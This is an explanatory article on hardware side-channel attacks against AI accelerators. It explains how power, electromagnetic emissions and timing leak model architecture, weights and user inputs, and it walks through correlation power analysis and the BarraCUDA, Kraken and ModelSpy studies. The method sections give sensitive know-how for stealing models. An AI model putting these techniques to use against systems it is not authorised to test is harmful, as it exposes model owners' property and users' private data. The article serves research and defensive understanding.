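# Hardware side-channel attacks on AI accelerators and how red teams simulate them

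## How AI hardware gives away what it computes

A hardware side-channel attack is an attempt to learn a secret from unintended signals (side channels) that depend on what a device is computing, such as its running time, power draw or radio emissions. AI accelerators are chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers have used signals from these chips to work out the design of models, recover some of the numbers inside them and reconstruct text that users typed. Most of this work took place in laboratories, on small models or single chips.

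Organisations can also test whether they are exposed by authorising a group, called a red team, to act as an attacker. Each agreed test, called an engagement, has a scope, rules and an end date. During an engagement, the organisers may grant the team a simulated success, known as a white card, in place of an attack it did not carry out.

### What the chip does when it runs a model

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple formula, the activation function. With three inputs, one such sum is

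c = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant that the model also learned. One sum together with its activation function makes up a neuron. A layer computes many of these sums from the same inputs, and taken together they amount to a multiplication of matrices. The number, type, order and size of the layers are the model's architecture.

The arithmetic is simple but there is a lot of it, so accelerators do it in parallel. A GPU splits a matrix multiplication among thousands of threads, which run the same program to compute different parts of the result. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 3,456 units for double-precision arithmetic alone, and each can multiply two numbers and add a third in every clock cycle. The weights of a large model do not fit into the fast memory beside these units, so the chip fetches them block by block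 from a larger, slower memory. Whether arithmetic or memory limits the chip's speed varies during a run.

Using a finished model in this way is called inference. Training also runs a forward pass through the layers, then a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which makes those changes.

### Why power, emissions, heat and timing follow the work

Part of a chip's power draw is constant. The rest comes from transistors switching on and off, and a logic gate uses this switching power only when one of its inputs changes. Power therefore depends on the numbers the chip is processing as well as on how busy it is. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had an A100 GPU multiply matrices of 16,384 rows and columns. When all the elements of each matrix had the same value,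 the GPU drew about 239 watts. With random values it drew about 398 watts, 67% more for the same number of multiplications. Tests with various arrangements of half zeros and half random numbers showed that power depended more on how much the values changed from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves. On an ordinary server processor, the difference in power between fixed and random values was 19%.

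The same currents also produce electromagnetic emissions, because a changing current creates a changing magnetic field. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, that methods for analysing power therefore work on emissions too. A GPU also contains memory clocks, voltage regulators and refresh circuits, each with its own electromagnetic signature. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes how these signatures act as carrier waves that rise and fall with the load on the chip, roughly as a radio station's carrier wave varies with its programme.

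The electrical energy a chip uses turns into heat, but the chip warms and cools slowly, so its temperature blurs together events that are separate in a power trace. A trace is one recording of a side-channel signal over time, usually covering one run of the model.

Computation time depends mainly on which operation is running. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) timed the common activation functions on an 8-bit microcontroller. ReLU, the simplest, replaces negative numbers with zero and took about 6 microseconds on average. Sigmoid took about 189 microseconds and softmax about 814, because both need exponentials and division.

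The values in a computation can also affect its timing, though on GPUs the link is looser. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises experiments by Gregersen and colleagues, who changed an A100's power draw by nearly 40% through the choice of values while the running time stayed the same to the microsecond. They used a matrix size at which the chip did not consistently throttle, that is, lower its clock to stay within its limits. Bhalachandra and colleagues ran their chip close to its power limit, and the random matrices took about 4% longer. On AMD's MI355X, the clock slows as the values change more from one instruction to the next, even when the board is below its power cap, probably because of a separate limit on current, according to *ZYFA* (2026). These timing differences could help an attacker, but they are harder to isolate because a GPU's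 clock also drifts with temperature and power, typically by 5–15% between measurements minutes or hours apart, according to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026).

A network's architecture affects the trace because larger layers take longer to compute. If two layers each have 1,000 inputs, but the first has 1,000 outputs and the second has 4,000, they need one million and four million multiplications respectively. On a chip that multiplies at a steady rate, the trace has a stretch of one pattern for the first layer, a brief change for the activation functions, and then a stretch about four times as long for the second layer. An observer can compare the layers' sizes without knowing the weights.

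Some real traces are almost as easy to read. Batina and colleagues recorded a network with one hidden layer of six neurons, and the six repetitions are easy to count by eye. Horváth and colleagues caution that simply counting the layers is often impossible on GPUs and on FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure), because so much happens at once. But they still found finer differences in traces from an FPGA accelerator running convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. A 1×4 kernel and a 2×2 kernel both hold four weights. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time over an image of 224×224 pixels, the first needs 198,016 multiplications and the second 198,916, a difference of less than half a percent. The averaged traces look alike at first glance but differ slightly in length. The group could even distinguish a 3×4 kernel from a 4×3 one,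 which need exactly the same number of multiplications on a square image.

### What there is to steal

The architecture is usually the first target. Many deployed models are variants of public designs, so an attacker who identifies the design may be able to load publicly available weights and obtain a fair substitute. The attacker can also use the substitute to test inputs meant to fool the original. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights. In every weight-recovery attack that Horváth and colleagues reviewed, the attackers either extracted the architecture first or assumed that they knew it.

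Weights are worth more than the architecture alone, because anyone who has both can run the model without paying for access or training. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing in the blog Computer Architecture Today, puts the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Rakin also stresses that an attacker with full knowledge of a stolen model is far better able to manipulate its answers or extract private data from it.

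Side channels can also expose users' private data, such as prompts, medical scans or faces in front of a camera. Encryption protects this data on its way to the chip, but an ordinary accelerator has to decrypt it before computing on it. Horváth and colleagues recorded the emissions of an FPGA that was classifying handwritten digits and identified the correct digit 88.6% of the time without knowing the architecture or weights. Other researchers have reconstructed text from the routing in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks.

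Training data can leak too. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, proof that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that models can retain portions of their training data, especially after fine-tuning on small, sensitive datasets.

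Cryptographic keys are much smaller than a model, at a few hundred or a few thousand bits, and are useful only if every bit is correct. But one key may protect all the weights in a machine's memory, or sign the statements that certify what the hardware is running (attestation).

A competitor or a regulator would like to know whether a company is training a new model or serving an old one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, studied this problem for regulators. They recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, apparently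 because memory speed limits this step. All the recordings came from one chip, so it is unknown whether the classifier would work on a different one.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker with physical access to the device gets the cleanest signal, by measuring in the near field, right at the chip, or on the wires that feed it. Such access is realistic for cameras, drones and cars, which anyone can buy and take apart. In a data centre, insiders have this access, including the cloud provider, which Horváth and colleagues count as a possible adversary.

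An attack from nearby is harder to carry out, but the attacker's presence is easier to explain. At a distance, the attacker can pick up only radiated waves (the far field), which are weaker and mixed with those from every other machine in the room. Nevertheless, in 2026 a group led by Han Jun at the Korean university KAIST demonstrated ModelSpy, an attack that uses an antenna on the other side of a wall to reconstruct the layer structure of a model running on a GPU.

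An attacker in the remaining position needs no sensor. Cloud companies rent out the same physical machine to several customers at once, and a co-tenant (another customer or program on that machine) can look for traces its neighbour leaves in shared parts. If the neighbour has just used a shared cache, a small, fast memory for recent data, the spying program's own requests take measurably longer or shorter. One co-tenant attack, *PolicySniff* (2026), uses a shared GPU to infer the internal state of AI agents. An outsider who only sends queries and times the replies also falls into this category, but has less information to work with.

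The type of signal an attacker measures does not always determine the access they need. Power can be measured with external instruments, but many chips also contain power sensors that software can read. Horváth and colleagues list about a dozen papers that exploit such built-in sensors.

### Reading and altering

All of these attackers only observe the hardware, whereas a fault attack makes it compute something wrong. The best-known example is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring cells. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia workstation GPUs. It defeats error-correcting memory, which Nvidia had spent a year recommending as the defense against such attacks, according to Amir (2026) in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. It also cuts the time needed to seize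 full control of the machine from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, according to 송 (2026) in *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*.

Tampering with hardware also does a different kind of harm from a side channel, which leaves a model's answers unchanged. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reports on research in which tampering with the hardware under a model leads it to give users faulty and dangerous answers. Mohammadi and colleagues count deliberate interference as an "active" side-channel attack, while Horváth and colleagues use "side-channel attack" only for passive observation. The narrower definition is more useful to a defender because an altered computation may produce noticeable errors, while a passive recording leaves nothing in the machine's logs.

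### From cryptographic keys to neural networks

The methods come from cryptography. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that an attacker who carefully times a device's private-key operations may be able to work out the key. Three years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun did the same with power draw. Two decades passed before anyone applied these methods to whole neural networks. Batina and colleagues did so in 2019 on two microcontrollers, using correlation power analysis, which ranks guesses at a secret by how well their predicted signals match the measured ones. Their copy of a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons scored 98.15%, against 98.16% for the original. *Cache Telepathy* (2020) examined attacks by a co-tenant. Inference consists largely of matrix multiplications cut into blocks,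 and the pattern of blocks in a shared cache helps an attacker work out the architecture. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues studied the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

Horváth and colleagues had classified 27 physical attacks by 2024. Thirteen were on FPGAs, eight on ordinary processors or microcontrollers and six on GPUs, and only one of the GPU attacks recovered weights. All the attacks assume conditions that favour the attacker, who is close to the hardware, faces no countermeasures and owns an identical device to practise on. To recover weights, the attacker must also know the model's inputs. None of the targets was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

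Batina and colleagues were optimistic that weight recovery would scale to large models, because the work their attack requires grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For example, if a weight lies between −5 and 5 and the attacker wants it to two decimal places, there are about 1,000 candidates. Guessing the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel one after another therefore takes about 9,000 trials, whereas guessing them together would mean 1,000⁹ combinations.

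Horváth and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Even if the effort grows only in proportion to the number of weights, it is still large for a network with millions of them, and most of the demonstrations stopped at a single kernel or the first layer. Errors also accumulate, because an attacker has to calculate the second layer's inputs from the weights recovered for the first, including any mistakes. In MobileNet, a compact image classifier, each value in the second layer depends on 27 kernels in the first, so by their estimate the variance of the error grows 27-fold and its typical size about fivefold. The group then added random noise to the weights of trained networks. To keep MobileNet's accuracy above 77.8%, the recovered weights had to match the originals at 99.94%, and the best extraction at the time reached 99.75%. DenseNet-121, which has more than four times as many layers, needed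 only about 99.7%, so depth alone does not determine how closely the weights must match.

This was a simulation, and a flawed copy can still be useful. Rakin agrees that no existing side channel can recover the billions of weights in a large language model, but thinks attackers should not need them all, because a model that gives the same answers on the inputs they care about would be enough. Coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each one takes up, could make it easier to produce such a model through ordinary training. The move to eight-bit number formats may also help attackers. Each weight then has at most 256 possible values, and Horváth and colleagues expect the smaller search to reduce both the work an attack takes and the errors that accumulate.

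## Recovering weights from a GPU's electromagnetic field

BarraCUDA and Kraken, the two main attempts to read weights out of a GPU from outside the chip, both rely on correlation power analysis, the method Batina and colleagues used to copy their digit classifier.

### How correlation ranks the guesses

The attacker gives the model a known input and records a trace. During the run, the chip multiplies a number from that input by a secret weight, adds the product to a running total and overwrites the old total with the new one in a register, a small storage cell next to the arithmetic units. Switching bits takes energy, so the signal at that moment should be stronger when more bits change. The number of bits that differ between the old and new totals is their Hamming distance.

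A leakage model is a formula that predicts how strong the signal should be for a given guess at the secret. In the most useful model here, the signal grows in proportion to the Hamming distance between a register's old and new values. A simpler model uses only the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1 bits in the new value. It fits when the register previously held zero or when the chip sends a number over a shared connection.

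The attacker cannot see the weight but can work through all its plausible values. For each guess they calculate what the new total would have been, count the bit changes and note the result as a prediction. They do this for every input they recorded, so that each guess ends up with its own list of predictions, one per trace. Then they compare each list with the measured signals, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

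r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the prediction for trace i, tᵢ is the signal measured in that trace at the chosen moment, and h̄ and t̄ are the averages. The correlation r is 1 if the signal rises and falls exactly in step with the predictions, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Subtracting the averages removes the constant part of the chip's power, and the division removes the scale, so the attacker does not need to know how much signal one bit change produces. The guess with the highest correlation is the best candidate.

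In this invented example, a register holds 7, or 00111 in binary, and the secret weight is 3. The attacker knows the register's value and considers 1, 2, 3 and 4 as possible weights. For an input of 1 and a guess of 3, the new total would be 7 + 3 × 1 = 10, or 01010. This differs from 00111 in three bits, so the attacker predicts three bit flips. The table lists the predictions for five inputs alongside the signals the attacker measured.

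| Input | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Guess 3 | Guess 4 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Correlation | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.50 | |

In this example, the chip gives off 10 units of signal plus 2 for each bit change. Noise lowers the second measurement by 1 and raises the fifth by 1, but the true weight still ranks first. Researchers count ranks from 0, so an attack succeeds when the true weight reaches rank 0.

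Attackers need many traces because real noise is many times larger than the signal. With n traces, a guess unrelated to the signal still reaches a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. For five traces that is 0.45, so the result in the table could easily be luck. If noise lowers the right guess's correlation to 0.01, it takes 250,000 traces to bring the chance correlations down to a fifth of that, or 0.002. Halving the right guess's correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

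The starting value of the register also matters. If it had held 0 instead of 7, the guesses 1, 2 and 4 would have produced identical predictions, because doubling a whole number only shifts its binary digits one place to the left. No number of traces could then have distinguished those guesses.

### One multiplication at a time, and several at once

A simple microcontroller comes close to this example because it does one multiplication at a time. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked the first weight of a small network on such a chip. The weight was 1.43, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. The group first recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights and learned from them what signal to expect for each number of 1 bits, rather than assuming a leakage model. After that, 171 traces were enough to recover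 all 32 bits in 99 out of 100 trials, and 263 were enough in every trial.

The hardest wrong guesses to rule out were a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the true weight, which differ from it only in the exponent. In one run, the correct value ranked above all 1,024 of its closest neighbours after seven traces but needed 446 to rank above these guesses. Fillo and colleagues had the advantage of practising on the same board they later attacked, and they recovered only one weight. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the precision of the weights is the main obstacle to recovering them.

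Parallel arithmetic is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built an array of multiplying units on an FPGA. All the units receive the same input at the same time, and each multiplies it by its own weight. The chip's total power is the sum of the units' contributions, and the attacker can predict only one of them because the others depend on unknown weights.

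In a noise-free simulation, the correct weight guess no longer ranked first once about 15 units ran in parallel. On the real FPGA, this happened at eight units, even with 100,000 traces. The attack on the first multiplication failed even with a single unit, because the signal from loading the next input masked the signal from storing the result. Brosch and colleagues solved this by guessing the first two weights together. There are 65,536 possible pairs of eight-bit weights, and about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the correct one.

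A GPU has hundreds or thousands of multiplying units, so its total power consumption should be useless for recovering weights. An attacker therefore has to measure the electromagnetic field in the near field, close enough to pick up some parts of the chip more strongly than others.

### BarraCUDA

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that weights can be recovered from a GPU's electromagnetic field. The researchers presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots, drones and cameras. The older board, the Jetson Nano, has 128 general-purpose cores and ran a network with 16-bit floating-point weights. The Jetson Orin Nano has 1,024 cores and ran a network with eight-bit integer weights.

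The attack depends on the fact that a GPU cannot calculate a long sum in one step. It builds the sum up from partial sums,

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

and overwrites a register each time. An attacker who already knows the weights up to wⱼ₋₁ can calculate sⱼ₋₁, guess wⱼ and predict the bit changes, exactly as in the example with the 7. Then they move on to the next weight.

Besides the architecture, the attacker has to know the order in which the software adds up the products. The group worked this out from the machine code that Nvidia's software generates. It also set its own weights on a practice board of the same type and used leakage assessment, a statistical test of whether a signal depends on the data, to find the moments in a trace when each weight affects the signal. A GPU does not always run its threads at exactly the same time, so the group had to line up the traces before comparing them.

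Most weights of trained image classifiers lie between −5 and 5, a range that contains about 35,000 16-bit values. Using up to 20 million traces per weight, the group recovered weights from the first two layers of a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier. Collecting the traces took ten days, aligning them took another one or two, and calculating each weight then took six minutes.

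Recovering the eight-bit weights took far fewer traces, 300,000 on average and 3 million at most, and recording them took one day. But the instruction that handles these weights multiplies four pairs of numbers at once and stores only the total, which can depend on four weights. That makes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations to test. This problem did not arise in the first layer, where each total depended on one weight. In a separate test on a fully connected layer, Horvath and colleagues set three out of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result.

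The group reported extracting 9,564 parameters on the Nano and 316 on the Orin Nano. The main experiment used random weights rather than trained ones, a choice that later turned out to matter. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that customers prevent physical access to the boards.

### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models run mostly on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Because these units do more at once, any one thread's contribution is harder to separate from the noise. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by a group with several of the same members, succeeded against Tensor Cores too. It recovered all 288 weights (32 kernels of 3×3 eight-bit weights) in the first layer of a network with two convolutional layers running on a Jetson Orin Nano.

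The first improvement was a better leakage model. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, known as warps, and the threads of a warp carry out the same instruction at nearly the same moment. BarraCUDA predicted the bit changes in a single thread and treated the other threads as noise. In Kraken's network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplied each weight by numbers from sixteen different positions in the image and stored sixteen new totals. The attacker knows all sixteen inputs, and all sixteen totals involve the same unknown weight, so a single guess yields a prediction for every one of them. Kraken adds these up:

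P = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

where HD is the Hamming distance. If the sixteen contributions varied independently and by equal amounts, predicting all of them instead of one would make the correlation four times as high and cut the number of traces to a sixteenth. The FPGA in the experiment by Brosch and colleagues worked the other way round, with one input and many unknown weights. Parallelism therefore hinders an attacker when it multiplies the number of secrets in the signal, but it helps when the chip applies one secret to many known inputs.

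The second improvement relies on the kernel sliding across the image, which means the same weight is used several times in one trace. Kraken adds the signal values from two or three of these moments, squares the total, and correlates the result with the sum of the predictions for those moments. The idea comes from attacks on masking, a defence that splits a secret into random parts so that no single moment in the trace reveals it. Kraken uses it only to get more information from each trace.

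It is hard to say how much the two steps save. Kraken reports that the warp model needed 300,000 traces on average and, in the next sentence, that 100,000 were sufficient on average, without explaining the difference. It contrasts this with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA required, but BarraCUDA's average for eight-bit weights, the type that Kraken attacked, was also 300,000. Going by the averages alone, the improvement could be anything from none to a threefold reduction in traces, although Kraken had the harder target, with Tensor Cores and a faster clock. Kraken's most striking figure, about 10,000 traces, comes from a single weight and from combining three moments.

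The attack also relied on chosen inputs. Each stored total in this network depends on four weights, so the group again set three of every four inputs to zero. Otherwise an attacker would have to guess all four weights together, which the group expects would also take more traces.

### A language model from a metre away

The same paper contains the first attempt to recover weights of a large language model from a distance. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion weights, running on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. The antenna stood 100 cm from the chip, behind a pane of glass. At that range, the attacker relies on the GPU's clock signal, a carrier wave whose strength varies slightly with the data.

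Horvath and colleagues recorded 2 million traces by repeating each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. Averaging the repetitions reduces random noise by a factor of about 22. The register they targeted held the sum of eight products, and they assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights. That left 5,106 candidates for the last one. They tested one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The true weight was at rank 0 in one matrix, rank 4 in the second and rank 11 in the third.

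Random guessing would have ranked the true weight about 2,550th on average, so the signal clearly contained information about the weights. But only one of the three attempts produced the right answer, and the results depended mostly on the assumption about the seven neighbours. The paper describes the attack's practical use as limited.

It is also uncertain whether the receiving antenna was in the far field, which is usually taken to begin at a distance of 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating part and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of 12 cm, that distance is about 1 cm. The authors caution that something other than the chip may be radiating. If it is a circuit board 30 cm long, the same formula puts the boundary at 1.5 metres, farther away than the receiving antenna was. The difference hardly matters to an eavesdropper a metre away, but it affects how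 well the result extends to longer distances.

Without knowing the seven neighbours, an attacker would have to guess eight 16-bit weights at once, which makes 2¹²⁸ combinations. The paper describes a shortcut for an attacker who could hold the other seven products constant while varying one input. Those seven would then contribute a single fixed number, and the attacker could guess that number and the remaining weight together, in about 2⁴⁴ combinations. The paper says this is not out of reach for someone with enough computers, but it takes 500 million times as many guesses as BarraCUDA tested for a 16-bit weight, and the attacker would have to repeat the search for every weight.

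A more basic problem with the shortcut is that users of a language model cannot set the individual numbers that enter its first layer. They choose the tokens (words or parts of words), and the model replaces each one with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Users therefore cannot set three of four numbers to zero, as Kraken did with images, or keep seven of eight constant. Horvath and colleagues conclude that chosen inputs will not work against language models and that an attacker would have to pick out the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. Nvidia does not disclose exactly how the Tensor Cores add up their products, and the paper leaves this for future work.

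### Why fine-tuning shrinks the target

An attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies do not train a language model from scratch but take an open one and adapt it to their own purposes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weights W as they are and learns a small correction, so that the layer computes with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A together have 2 × 8 × 2,048 = 32,768, less than 1% as many. Anyone can download W, so only B and A are secret.

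This saving does not help with the difficulties above. The correction receives its inputs from the same embeddings, so chosen inputs fail for it too. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, recovering even 32,768 weights would take about four and a half months on a single graphics card, and a model has many such matrices. Some operators also add BA to W before they put the model into service, so the attacker has to find a small change spread over all 4.2 million weights. The far-field test did not resolve these difficulties because it targeted weights of the original Llama model, not a LoRA correction. The argument also does not apply to companies that train their own models and keep all the weights secret.

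### Whether the attack scales

Whether an attacker could copy a whole model depends on how much of the work must be repeated for every weight. Working out the order in which the software computes its sums takes skill, but the attacker does it only once for each type of layer. One set of traces can be used to recover many weights, because every run of the model uses all of them. Even traces recorded with chosen inputs work for an entire fully connected layer, whatever its width, because all its neurons receive the same inputs.

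The attacker must, however, repeat the calculation for each weight. At six minutes per weight, a million weights would take one graphics card about eleven years, and a billion would take a thousand cards just as long. Because the work divides easily among machines, Horvath and colleagues thought that extracting all of EfficientNet-B0, with its millions of weights, was beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

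That estimate rests on the belief that deeper layers need no more traces than shallow ones, which the BarraCUDA paper states explicitly. Three of its authors have since helped to show that this is wrong. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker with impossibly good equipment, who reads off the exact Hamming distance or Hamming weight at every step without any noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, the standard encryption method. Image classifiers turned out to be much harder, even when the goal was only a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original:

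| Model | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 0.55 million | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so depth must account for most of the difference between them. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth, roughly doubling with each layer. The attempt on ResNet-18 reached the second-to-last layer and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000.

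One cause is that a classifier discards information as it reduces thousands of pixels to a single label. The deeper the layer, the less its inputs vary from one image to the next, and many of them are zero. This makes correlation less effective, because it can tell two guesses apart only by using inputs for which they lead to different predictions. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data more thoroughly with every step.

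The other cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values lie 0.0078 apart, so if the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the total stays at 8. A product of 0.002 also leaves it at 8, so the two guessed weights behind these products look identical. Qaiss and colleagues compared each true weight with its closest neighbour. For the second weight in a kernel, the two led to the same total for about half of all inputs. Towards the end of long kernels, where the total has grown large, the share approached 100%. Even 150,000 perfect traces did not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

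Rounding also has an upside for the attacker, because it limits the build-up of errors that Horváth and colleagues warned about in their 2024 survey. In the newer simulation, the errors were often tiny, and later steps tended to remove them. When the group changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the totals returned to their correct values within a few additions. The ReLU function also helps, since it turns any negative number into zero, whether or not the number was correct.

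The attacker can also improve the chance of success by choosing suitable inputs. The simulated attack recovered far more of the deeper layers with photographs of the kind the model was trained on than with random pixels. In another variant, the group attacked each weight at the image position where its inputs varied most. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

All these figures assume a perfect signal. To find out what realistic noise would do, Qaiss and colleagues first reproduced BarraCUDA's experiment in simulation. They used the same kind of random weights and, as in the original, gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights. They then raised the noise until the attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's, consistent with the original results. At that noise level, they attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0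 without supplying the correct earlier values. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's.

The noise level is an estimate because it could not be measured directly from the BarraCUDA data. The simulation also used only one moment per weight, so it does not show how much Kraken's method of combining several moments would help. But if the number of traces needed doubles with each layer, reducing it by a factor of ten or even a hundred would extend the attack by only a few layers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. None of the simulated networks was a transformer, so the number of traces could grow at a different rate for language models. Qaiss and colleagues nevertheless consider their techniques unlikely to scale to such models, and they do not expect better equipment and more traces to change that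 without a new kind of attack.

### A copy that is good enough

Before this simulation, Rakin expressed doubts in Computer Architecture Today (April 2026) about recovering a language model's weights, and added that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for a smaller vision model. The more realistic goal is functional equivalence. If the original model computes f(x), the attacker only needs a model, with any weights, that computes a function g where g(x) = f(x) on the inputs that matter to the attacker.

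The simulation supports Rakin on the value of such copies. For the small classifier, 5,000 noise-free traces produced a copy as accurate as the original, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. Adversarial examples (images with small changes that make a classifier fail) designed on this copy fooled the original about as often as those designed on an exact duplicate. However, the exponential growth with depth in the table above already applies to working copies. Accepting functional equivalence reduces the effort needed at every depth, but that effort still grows as networks get deeper.

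An attacker could also combine partial theft with ordinary training. They can tell where the extraction begins to fail, because the best guess no longer stands out from the rest. They can then keep the layers recovered up to that point and train the others from scratch. In experiments by Qaiss and colleagues, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. Rakin sees the need for suitable training data as the weak point of all such hybrid methods, since the owner of a valuable model usually keeps its data private.

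Side channels can also support other ways of copying a model. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds on attacks that only send queries and look at the answers. These attacks search for inputs at which a neuron is about to switch on. At such a point the neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, which gives the attacker one equation for its weights, and enough equations determine the weights up to a common factor. It is difficult to tell from the answers alone which neuron has switched. The electromagnetic signal can reveal whether a particular neuron is on or off. This is much coarser information than the value of a weight and probably easier to measure.

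With language models, some researchers try to recover users' questions and the model's answers instead of the weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) does this using the electromagnetic emissions of small devices.

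## Identifying a model's architecture from radio emissions, power and heat

An attacker needs far less signal to identify a model's architecture than to recover its weights, because layers differ in how long they run and how heavily they use the chip's memory, and these differences can be visible in a single trace. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, describes ModelSpy, the attack that works through a wall, which needs an average of 0.12 seconds of recording.

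### From the power cable to the next room

ModelSpy had two important predecessors. In one, Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable with a three-dollar sensor. A GPU finishes one operation, such as a convolution, before it starts the next, and is nearly idle in between, so the field drops sharply at each boundary. Between the drops, the signal depends on the type of operation and the amount of data, but hardly on the data's values. The group trained a neural network to identify the operation at each moment of the signal. Other networks then estimated each layer's settings, such as kernel size and stride (how many pixels the kernel moves at a time).

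Separate estimates can contradict each other, so the group adjusted them until every layer fitted the next. For a convolutional layer, the width of the output follows from the width of the input:

n_out = ⌊(n_in + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

Here k is the width of the kernel, s is the stride, p is the number of zeros added at each edge of the image, and the brackets mean rounding down. An image 224 pixels wide with k = 3, p = 1 and s = 1 stays 224 pixels wide, and with s = 2 it shrinks to 112. If the estimate for the next layer's input is 110, at least one estimate must be wrong. An optimisation program looks for whole numbers that satisfy all such equations and stay as close as possible to the original estimates.

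Out of 64 test networks, 40 came out with every operation correct. But the sensor had to be within millimetres of the cable.

Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, extended the attack to a distance of two metres and then through an office wall. They recorded emissions from the GPU's memory clock, which vary in strength with memory accesses. To meet interference rules, manufacturers vary this clock's frequency slightly, which spreads its energy over a wider band. The group reversed this spreading computationally, filtered out the noise and then identified the layers largely by eye. A convolutional layer begins with strong spikes, rises and falls in an arc and ends in a gap, while a fully connected layer looks even throughout.

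The length of each segment gave clues to the layer's settings. At one input size, doubling the number of 3×3 kernels from 32 to 64 roughly doubled the length. But a layer with 64 kernels of 3×3 and a stride of 1 took about as long as one with 256 kernels of 5×5 and a stride of 4, so an attacker would need several runs to decide between them. Short operations such as ReLU were hard to tell apart, and with very small images even the larger layers no longer stood out. Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary.

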